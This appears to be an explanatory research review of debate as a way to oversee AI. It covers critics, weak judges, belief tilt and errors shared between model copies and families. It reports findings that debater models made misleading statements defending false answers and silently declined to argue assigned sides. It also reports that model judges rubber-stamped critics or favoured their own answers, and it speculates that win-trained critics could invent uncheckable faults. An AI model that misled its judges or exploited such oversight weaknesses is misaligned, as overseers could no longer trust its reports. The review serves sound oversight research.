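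A separate test supports the first condition. The researchers gave the same transcripts of the larger Qwen model's debates about code to a stronger judge, the model that had written them. The gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did no better than the weaker one with debates, but much better without them. A critique can apparently raise a weak judge to about the level of a strong one, but it does little for a judge that is already strong.

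In one example of checking, a program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which a certain total equaled a requested number. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program also accepted requests for 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through an input that neither debater had tried and found the bug.

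But on another task, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed after consultancy, but only 31% of those after debate. In the three successful pairings, the figure after debate was at least 91%. No person checked these reviews. Also, neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the study can't show whether either is enough by itself.

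It is also unclear how independent the successful judges were. In June, Elasky and colleagues reported that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers also suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better critic despite instructions to check for themselves, in which case they would miss whatever the critic missed.

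### Taking away the rebuttals

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, and the differences in their scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Further replies sometimes made a weak judge more likely to approve. For the smaller Qwen pair on code, they turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, without making the judge more accurate.

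The critic had read the proposer's answer before commenting on it, so only the proposer's chance to reply turned out to be unnecessary. Two speeches written in isolation might not have done as well.

Elasky and colleagues also tried a version of double consultancy on the two Qwen pairings for code. Each consultant wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge marked both. With two consultants instead of one, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger pair, which could be chance, and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller pair.

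These results look worse than those from 2024, but Arnesen and colleagues had assigned their consultants opposite answers, so the judge always saw a case against the wrong one. Two copies of Qwen that each pick their own answer may pick the same one, or two different wrong ones. Neither copy looks for faults in the other's work, so the judge has more advocacy to read but no criticism. The researchers call this test preliminary, and they didn't run it on the logic puzzles.

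Letting two proposers answer each other can make the judge less accurate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a program and defend it. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate if the copies made their cases separately and 11% accurate if they debated. Two confident speakers answering each other's objections may have made it seem that at least one must be right. However, the researchers later traced much of the effect to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the problem set, so the 11% shouldn't be taken as typical.

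### Letting both sides change their minds

Debaters with fixed positions must keep defending them even after hearing a good objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change their answers. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and collected 620 expert-level questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. Over up to five rounds, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

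Judges were right 62.1% of the time after these cooperative exchanges, 57.0% after double consultancy and 49.2% after debates with fixed sides. Guessing at random would have scored 50%, so the debates did not help these judges choose.

The judge had little to do in the cooperative version. The models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. Jiang and colleagues express its accuracy roughly as

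T + D × q

where T is the share of cases in which the models agree on the right answer, D is the share in which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of then choosing correctly. D was about 2%, so the judge's own ability hardly mattered. In a debate with fixed sides, T is zero and D is one, which leaves everything to the judge.

This also explains why weak judges gained most from cooperation. With GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges were on average 6.3 points more accurate after cooperation than after debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate after debate. Elasky and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their critic helped judges who could check its claims. A judge who can't check anything is better off with two advisers who have already agreed on an answer.

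Always believing the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative exchange. Cooperation's gain over double consultancy came entirely from GLM and Kimi; GPT-4o and Claude did slightly worse cooperating than making separate cases. But the models weren't simply deferring to the stronger partner. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, cooperation averaged 59% across the twelve test conditions, compared with 42% for debate.

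None of this tests self-debate, because the partners were always different models, paired on questions where they disagreed. Two copies of one model will often start with the same answer, and if it is wrong, they have no disagreement to resolve. Even different models sometimes settled on the wrong answer together, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The researchers also assume both models are honestly looking for the truth, but debate is meant to cope with a model that isn't.

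### One answer, one critique, one verdict

In the cheapest self-debate with good evidence behind it, the model writes an answer, a second copy says whether it is right and why, and the judge decides. In the Claude pairing, the critique and verdict cost Elasky and colleagues about $0.76 per puzzle, on top of the original answer, compared with $1.55 for full debate. The critique raised the judge's score by 14 points and added $0.33 to the $0.43 cost of a verdict on the answer alone.

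Anyone using this method on code or logic puzzles has little reason to include rebuttals, at least with models like these, but other kinds of question may need them. When the question is about code, the judge can test a counterexample without hearing from the proposer again. But in the prime-counting game, each of Bob's choices depended on what Alice had just said. Neither study told its debaters to narrow a dispute in this way. Their results show that a second round of free-form argument adds little, but not whether a structured exchange would add more.

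Rebuttals also protect the proposer from false criticism. On the programming tasks, the critics objected to between 4% and 16% of correct programs. In one of these debates, the critic traced through a correct program but left out the step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step. If the debate had ended with the critique, the judge would have had to notice the mistake alone.

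Such false alarms were uncommon enough to do little harm here, but these critics had not been trained to win. A critic rewarded each time the judge rejects an answer could learn to invent faults that the judge can't easily check, and the proposer's reply may then be the best defence. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many answers and selecting the most successful. It found that a rebuttal led to more accurate answers on code and logic puzzles but less accurate ones on formal proofs.

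## Does a model argue better for what it already believes?

Even with identical weights, two copies of a model may not find their sides equally easy to argue, because the model usually leans toward one answer before the debate starts. The copy arguing against that answer may be less persuasive or concede partway through, and sometimes it barely argues its side. The debate then tilts toward what the model already believed. Here, "believed" means only that the model gives that answer consistently when asked.

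A model's tendency to argue better for what it already believes helps the judge only when that belief is true. In the leap-year debate, this tendency favours the critic if the model knows the full rule, and the side defending the faulty function if it doesn't.

### What a tilt does to the verdict

Suppose the side the model believes wins 70% of its debates, whether or not the belief is true. If the model is right on 90% of questions, the judge reaches the right verdict 66% of the time:

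0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Someone who skipped the debate and asked the model directly would be right 90% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of questions, the verdict is right 46% of the time, which is better than asking the model but worse than tossing a coin.

The judge in this example learns only what the model believes, and learns it unreliably. For a debate to add anything, the believed side has to win less often when the belief is false. Let a be the share of questions on which the model is right, t the believed side's win rate when the belief is true, and f its win rate when the belief is false. The judge's accuracy is then

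a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Arnesen and colleagues ran debates about hidden stories and recorded which answer the model would have chosen to defend. If that choice is a fair guide to what the model believed, t was 82.5% and f was 34.3%, which gives some idea of realistic values.

| Model is right when asked | Verdict is right if the believed side always wins 70% | Verdict is right at the rates from the hidden stories |
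|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 81% |
| 70% | 58% | 77% |
| 40% | 46% | 72% |

At the second set of rates, a debate beats asking the model directly only if the model is right on fewer than about 79% of questions. The threshold would probably be lower if the debaters had no story to quote, because the copy arguing against the model's belief would have less evidence. Experimenters should report t and f separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

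### Beliefs measured before the debate

The most direct test of whether a model's beliefs affect how well it argues is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. The researchers collected 300 questions of morality and opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

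The models debated one another in every pairing and argued both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If one debater's rating is d points above another's, its predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

When the debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 76% in their debates. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models rated higher when arguing for their own belief. On this scale, the 70% win rate in the example above corresponds to a gap of about 147 points.

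GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, without being told which side the model favoured. It more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes more effort than telling the truth and often produces a more elaborate story.

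The judge's own opinions may also explain this result. On a typical question, Haiku picked the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts, even though the debaters kept changing. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and could win with the worse argument. The experiment can't separate this effect from better advocacy. It also paired only different models, so it doesn't measure how much a model's beliefs would tilt a debate against itself.

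People seem to argue about equally well for either side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people and models tried to change someone's mind about questions in physics, probability and logic. In the last of five conversations, human persuaders succeeded 50% of the time when arguing for the answer they had chosen themselves and 48% when arguing against it. Whether the answer was true mattered much more. They succeeded 65% of the time for true answers and 33% for false ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

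### Copies that concede or don't try

Debaters sometimes abandoned their assigned side in a small experiment on 50 factual questions, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. On the mathematics and physics questions, the prompts told the debaters to act as experts in the subject. In several of these debates, both models gave up their assigned answers midway, sometimes for answers that weren't among the options. Some debaters defending a wrong answer admitted the mistake and offered to work out the right one with their opponent. Claude once wrote a note to the human evaluator, acknowledging that it had been told to hold its position but explaining that a mathematician has to admit when an argument is wrong.

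Jones and colleagues counted such concessions in their conversations, where a model argued with a person instead of another debater. Models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Among people who had started out disagreeing, models persuaded 71% when they didn't concede and 8% when they did.

Almost half of the models' concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Models assigned to argue that the starter reached half its ten-day size on day 5 conceded 54% of the time. The correct answer is day 9. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever conceded. Concessions therefore seem most likely when simple arithmetic can show that a claim is false, and an opponent could probably have won those debates anyway.

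Some models never argued for their assigned answer. This happened in 5.4% of the conversations about false answers and 1.5% of those about true ones, and a search for explicit concessions found less than a third of these cases. In a debate, such a failure could mislead the judge more than an open refusal, which would make clear that one case is missing. The judge may think that both sides had a proper hearing after what was in effect a consultancy for the answer the model believes.

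Newer models may concede less often. Most of the conversations used GPT-4.5, but in the last experiment GPT-5 conceded in none of 702. The researchers had by then removed the questions with the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations about false answers. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of its conversations defending falsehoods, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Debates are more even when a model follows instructions more reliably, but the judge then loses concessions as an honest signal of which answer is false.

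That signal is only as reliable as the model's knowledge. The models could generally answer these questions correctly when asked, so nearly every false answer was also one they didn't believe. A copy assigned to defend a true answer might concede just as readily if the model believed that answer was false.

### Persuading a third copy

Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, used self-debate to measure how firmly models hold their opinions. They took statements from the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views, and added others about misinformation, as well as nonsense statements, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. A model rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10. Two copies then debated the statement, one for and one against, with two turns each, and a third copy read the debate and gave a new rating.

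In a second version, the researchers told the copy defending the model's initial view to argue badly. In one debate, the model had disagreed strongly (−8) with the claim that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit. The copy arguing against the claim hesitated and rambled, and the third copy's rating moved to −2.

| Model | Spread of repeated ratings without a debate | Average shift after a balanced debate | Average shift when the favoured side argued badly |
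|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1, small version | 0.09 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large shifted more than twice as much when its favoured side argued weakly. The small Llama model shifted by almost nine points however well its favoured side argued, and Qwen hardly shifted. The paper presents these as overall averages, but the same numbers appear in its results for politics alone, so they may not cover the other topics.

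Rennard and colleagues also found that balanced debates tended to strengthen the view a model already held. In their printed example, the third copy's support for adoption by same-sex couples rose from 8 to 10. We would expect this if a self-debate feeds the model's own belief back to it, but the cause is uncertain. The third copy shared the debaters' leanings and had a reminder of its first rating. In the published prompts, the copy that agreed with the statement also always spoke last.

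The experiment shows what happens when one side argues badly, but it doesn't measure how often a model argues badly without being told to. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used legal cases and varied the debaters' preparation instead of their effort. A model argued against itself before a judge model, and only one of the two copies received a summary of the arguments from the original case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocate models with four judges. A model can evidently argue one side better than the other when only one copy has good material, and it may well know more arguments for the answer it believes.

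### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers often repeat a debate with the sides swapped. When the debaters are two different models, this stops a difference in skill from deciding the result. In a self-debate, swapping sides doesn't remove the effect of the model's beliefs, because both copies favour the same answer.

Swapping the speaking order is still worthwhile. When debaters took turns in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing but one.

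Using two different models could reduce the tilt on questions where they disagree, since each could defend the answer it believes. Where they agree, one still has to argue against its belief. None of these studies measured whether the tilt is smaller with two models than with one.

Another remedy is to let debaters choose their sides, but two copies of a model will usually choose the same one. Kenton and colleagues therefore had one copy defend the answer the model would choose and another defend the alternative. The opponent helped judges reject the model's wrong answers, but when the model chose correctly, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy. In the formula, adding an opponent lowered both t and f, which helps overall only if the model is wrong often enough.

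A model's choice of side may not reveal its belief either. Before some debates, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gave models a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with theirs. The models then often chose the side this judge would prefer, although they rarely chose a side they disagreed with when they knew nothing about the judge. A model trained to win might also choose the side it expects a real judge to prefer.

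Experimenters can also forbid concessions so that the judge hears two cases. The prompts in that study instructed debaters never to abandon their side, and Carro and colleagues required a consistent line of argument in 2026 for a similar reason. But a concession may be the most informative thing a debater could write. One compromise would be to let a debater finish its case, then ask it separately whether it still considers that side right and record the answer. The judge would have to treat that answer as the model's opinion, with the same weaknesses as asking the model directly without a debate.

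The legal experiment suggests giving the weaker side better material. That is easy when the arguments already exist, as in a decided court case. For a new question, someone has to find them first, and another copy of the model may have the same trouble thinking of them.

Finally, training that rewards a model for winning from either side, as self-play does, gives it an incentive to get better at arguing against its own beliefs. But equal advocacy isn't enough to make verdicts accurate. If both sides won half the time regardless of the truth, t and f would both be 50%, and so would the judge's accuracy. For the judge to do better, the true side must win on the evidence against an opponent that has practised defending claims the model considers false.

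### Questions with no agreed answer

Much of the evidence for a tilt comes from questions about morality and politics. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the formula above doesn't apply to them. A debate about them can still be unfair to one side, and it can produce a winner where a reasonable person would decline to name one.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, from political controversies like abortion to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They first asked five models for their answers, with "debatable" as an option. They then had two copies of each model debate each question for three rounds while a third copy judged and could call a tie. In another test, the judge compared two separately written cases, much as in double consultancy. The table shows how often each model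 stayed neutral on controversial public questions.

| Model | Asked directly | Comparing two separate cases | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 37.5% |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality. But all five models called more ties after a debate than after reading two separate cases, so the loss of neutrality may come mainly from asking the models to compare arguments, not from the debate. The prompts for the two tests also differed. And "debatable" and "tie" don't mean quite the same thing, because a judge can think one side argued better and still consider the question open.

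When the researchers changed the debaters' model, the share of ties depended mostly on the judge. Replacing the debaters is therefore unlikely to make a decisive judge neutral. Using such verdicts as training rewards could teach a model to take sides on questions it had previously called debatable.

For these questions, the arguments for each side may be more useful to a reader than the verdict. But if the model argues one side worse than the other, a reader might reject that view only because it was argued badly. One way to check is to ask people who hold each view whether the model made their case as well as they would have.

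## Which mistakes do two copies of a model share?

A model that argues both sides equally well can still mislead the judge if both copies overlook the same mistake. When neither copy is hiding mistakes on purpose, the chance that both overlook one depends on where the mistake came from.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A copy may drop a minus sign in a calculation it gets right nine times out of ten. This is a slip, a mistake the model has the knowledge to avoid, and a second copy probably won't make it in the same place. A shared error comes from the weights, which both copies have, so the second copy tends to repeat it.

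Missing knowledge and learned misconceptions both cause shared errors, but they can look different to a judge. Suppose two copies have to say when a village bridge opened. If their training data never mentioned the bridge, one may guess 1871 and the other 1904. Neither can correct the other, but the judge can at least see that they disagree. If the training data repeated a wrong date, both copies will probably give that date with confidence. The critic then has nothing to object to, and more copies would probably give the same wrong date.

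### What a second estimate removes

Suppose someone averages the two copies' estimates of the year. Each estimate is off by a fixed bias b, which both copies share, plus a random part with variance σ² (its average squared size). Let ρ be the correlation between the two random parts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the two estimates has an expected squared error of

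b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

The expected squared error of a single estimate is b² + σ², where b is the bias the copies share and σ is the standard deviation of the random error. If b and σ are both 10 years, the expected squared error is 200. Averaging two estimates reduces it to 150 if their random errors are uncorrelated, but only to 190 if the correlation ρ is 0.8. Even averaging a thousand copies can't reduce it below 100, because averaging doesn't change b².

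A different model might have a different bias. If its dates run 10 years early where the first model's run 10 years late, and the random parts are again unrelated, the biases cancel and the expected squared error falls to 50. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes equal bias, which is reasonable for two copies of one model but much less so for two different models.

A critic in a debate can point out a mistake, which averaging answers can't do, but it has to notice the mistake first, and it has the same bias as the proposer.

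### Two hundred wrong answers

Suppose we are choosing a critic for a model that has given 200 wrong answers, of which 120 are slips and 80 are errors that its copies share. A second copy catches 75% of the slips and 5% of the shared errors. A different model, which is weaker overall but doesn't share all its misconceptions, catches half of each.

| Who checks the answers | Slips caught (of 120) | Shared errors caught (of 80) | Total |
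|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| One different model | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Two copies | about 112 | about 8 | about 120 |
| One copy and one different model | 105 | 42 | 147 |

The last two rows assume that, within each type of mistake, the two checkers miss errors independently. A copy and a different model then both miss a slip 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, and both miss a shared error 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of the time. Two copies probably do worse than the table shows, because the second will usually miss any misconception the first missed.

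The copy would be the better single checker if slips made up more than about 64% of the mistakes. In this example, the copy catches 47% of the mistakes, which happens to match the share of its own wrong answers that gpt-oss-120B objected to in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. That experiment didn't separate slips from shared errors, so we can't use it to check whether the other percentages are realistic. The example also ignores false objections to correct answers.

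The different model is useful mostly because it catches half of the shared errors. If it had learned from much the same data and caught only 20% of them, it and the copy would together catch about 124 mistakes, hardly more than two copies would.

### What a fresh copy can catch

Researchers had models criticise their own answers before most of the debate experiments described so far. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues showed people a model's critiques while they looked for flaws in answers. People with this help found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, though the largest increase was in minor flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used, and they rated the answers lower. However, the researchers had trained the critic on data from the same group of people, and people can find more flaws without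 reaching more accurate verdicts.

Models have done poorly at correcting their own work without outside help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful self-correction using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. In some studies, models asked to check their work changed right answers to wrong ones.

One reason may be that a model treats its own text differently from other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models as part of their own output and as another person's writing. Models often fixed an error in the other person's writing but left it in their own. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning roughly that a model's success rate fell by that proportion when the error was in its own text. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%. The open models in the main test did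 not reason at length before answering, and models trained to do so may have a smaller blind spot.

A self-debate should avoid much of this problem, because the critic reads the answer as an opponent's. *Cross-Context Review* makes the same argument for reviewing work in a fresh session, although it didn't measure the blind spot directly. This only helps the critic catch mistakes the model already knew how to correct. If the model had learned the leap-year rule wrongly, the faulty function would look correct to it even in someone else's text.

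### When people argue with themselves

Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half later simply estimated each date again. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. Herzog and Hertwig call this technique dialectical bootstrapping.

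They then averaged each person's two estimates and measured how much closer the average was to the truth than the first estimate. For comparison, they averaged people's first estimates with those of other participants.

| Second estimate | Average reduction in error | How often the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
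| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column explains most of the pattern. If an event happened in 1700, estimates of 1710 and 1720 average to 1715, which is no closer, on average, than picking one at random. Estimates of 1710 and 1680 average to 1695, which is closer than either. People who argued against themselves drew on different knowledge the second time, so their errors were more likely to cancel.

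Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's own opposing opinion is worth about half of someone else's. That figure is rough, because the advantage of someone else's opinion over the person's own opposing one had a margin of error from −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points and just missed statistical significance. About a quarter of the people who argued against themselves became less accurate.

White and Antonakis later reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no advantage in having people argue against themselves over simply asking them again. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the result depends on the measure. Part of the disagreement was over people who gave the same date twice, which happened in about 20% of cases when they were asked again and 1% when they had to argue against themselves.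 Herzog and Hertwig saw no reason to remove this difference from the comparison, since the technique is partly meant to overcome people's reluctance to change their minds.

Telling a second copy of a model to attack the first copy's answer is a similar technique, and it might also work by making the model use knowledge it would otherwise ignore. But averaging dates involves no judge, and a student's memory of history is very different from a model's weights. The experiment suggests only that arguing against oneself can help more than answering the question again, but less than getting a second person's view.

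### Do different models make different mistakes?

A rival model is useful as a critic only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, but companies train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

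Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

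Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend has continued, replacing the second copy with another developer's model helps less now than it did with older models.

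These studies show that different models share many mistakes, but not whether they share as many as two copies of one model do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the two cases on a set of hard questions. The correlation in being right or wrong, r, was 0.80 between separate answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. Unlike ρ in the averaging formula, r reflects shared errors as well as random ones.

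If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability

p + r(1 − p)

If p is 15%, then when a model's first answer is wrong, a second answer from the same model is also wrong 83% of the time, and an answer from a different model is wrong 51% of the time. If the errors were independent, the second answer would be wrong only 15% of the time, so different models also share many mistakes. But a different model would still have the right answer to almost half of the questions the first model got wrong, compared with about a sixth for a copy. These figures are for answering a question again, so a critic that can read the first answer and look for faults may do better.

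Some mistakes are common to nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, sometimes with the same wrong answer. Chen found that all 67 models in a 2026 test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. Errors in the answer key could explain some of these cases, because they would make every correct model look wrong.

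Multiple-choice questions can hide these shared failures. When Chen asked 79 science questions with a list of possible answers, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the list, there were ten that no model got right. When many models choose from a short list, one of them will often guess correctly.

### Relatives, rivals and exact copies

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether choosing a checker from a different model family reduces shared mistakes. The researchers had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether the same claims were true. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. Looking for disagreement between the models would not reveal these mistakes.

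If each model accepts a share p of the false claims and their mistakes have correlation r, the false-agreement rate is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues took most of their measurements with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers call the benefit of mixing families "largely illusory".

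However, their same-family pairs were two different models, not two copies of one. Exact copies that read a claim in the same way would repeat every mistake, so r would be 1. With p at 21%, about the average error rate for the first type of probe, the formula gives these results:

| Pair | Correlation between mistakes | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Identical verdicts | 1 | 21% |
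| Same family | 0.36 | 10.4% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.7% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 0 | 4.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any other model, even a related one. Copies in a real debate write different text under different instructions, so their verdicts won't be identical and their false-agreement rate should be below 21%, though Gorbett and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how far below.

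The formula also suggests that a more accurate critic can help more than one from a different family. If one model in the same-family pair accepted only 10% of false claims, false agreement would fall from 10.4% to about 6.5%, even if the correlation stayed the same. The experiment is consistent with this. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims that both had accepted, but a more accurate probe trained only to recognise true claims did better.

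Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72, they must share an error. But a model with a firm misconception accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it never contradicts itself. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, after correction for a tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone could confirm only 2% to 11%.

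### What mixed groups have shown

Most of the evidence on combining models comes from votes, not from debates before a judge. In Chen's test, a vote among three different models of similar quality was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one. When the models differed in quality, voting was usually less accurate than relying on the best one, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one. On the hard questions, the gap averaged 10 points.

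Adding more models quickly stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

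With r at 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The best single model was about as accurate as all nine voting together on one dataset and more accurate on two others. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same measure. By this formula, two answers from the same model in Chen's test were worth 1.1 votes, while two answers from different models were worth 1.4.

Groups that discuss their answers have produced mixed results. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model personas such as mathematician, lawyer and economist, then compared discussion with a simple vote. On school mathematics problems, a vote without discussion was 93.7% accurate and the best form of discussion 89.0%. On medical questions, discussion was slightly more accurate, at 84.2% against 82.4% for the vote. Personas don't change a model's weights, so the experiment didn't test groups of different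 models.

Choi and colleagues also ran a version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it. On formal logic questions, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. The copies had evidently found many right answers and then given them up. A judge who could recognise a right answer when it appeared might recover some that a vote at the end would miss.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested mixed groups of ten, with five copies each of two models. On hard arithmetic problems, a group of Qwen and Llama models was 33.7% accurate after discussion, compared with 58.8% for an all-Qwen group. Mixing caused a similar drop when the models revised their answers without talking to each other, so the drop was probably due mainly to weaker members rather than the discussion. The mixed groups were also about as likely to conform as groups of copies.

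*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) tested groups of models in which one member tried to mislead the others. Replacing one honest model from the misleading model's family with an honest model from another family improved the group's results in every setting. A model from another family may help because it is more capable, as well as because it makes different mistakes.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing different models in a debate usually brought no improvement, and that the models tended to reinforce one another's errors. One method it tested was closer to self-debate, with two copies of a model arguing the affirmative and negative sides and, in the method's original design, another copy acting as judge. All five models tested, most of them small, were less accurate on text questions with this method than when answering alone, by 1.7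 to 12.9 percentage points. The judge had the same weights as the debaters, so it had no independent way to catch their misconceptions.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a general reason for such results. If every member of a group has the same evidence, discussion can't add information about the right answer. It can only help them use that evidence better, which asking one model several times can also do. In nine published studies, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than comparisons that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. The argument applies less directly to debate before a weaker judge, who may learn something new from the debaters.

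None of these experiments tests both a copy of the model and a different, equally capable model as critics before the same judge. The voting results suggest that the different model would catch more mistakes, but they can't show whether it would convince the judge.

### A judge that makes the same mistakes

Using a rival model can create another problem when the judge is also a model, because the judge may favor its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and even the models with the weakest answers did this. The quality of the answers didn't explain the difference.

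Judges can also favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that work with images as well as text. In nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that simple comparisons can confuse this bias with real differences in quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

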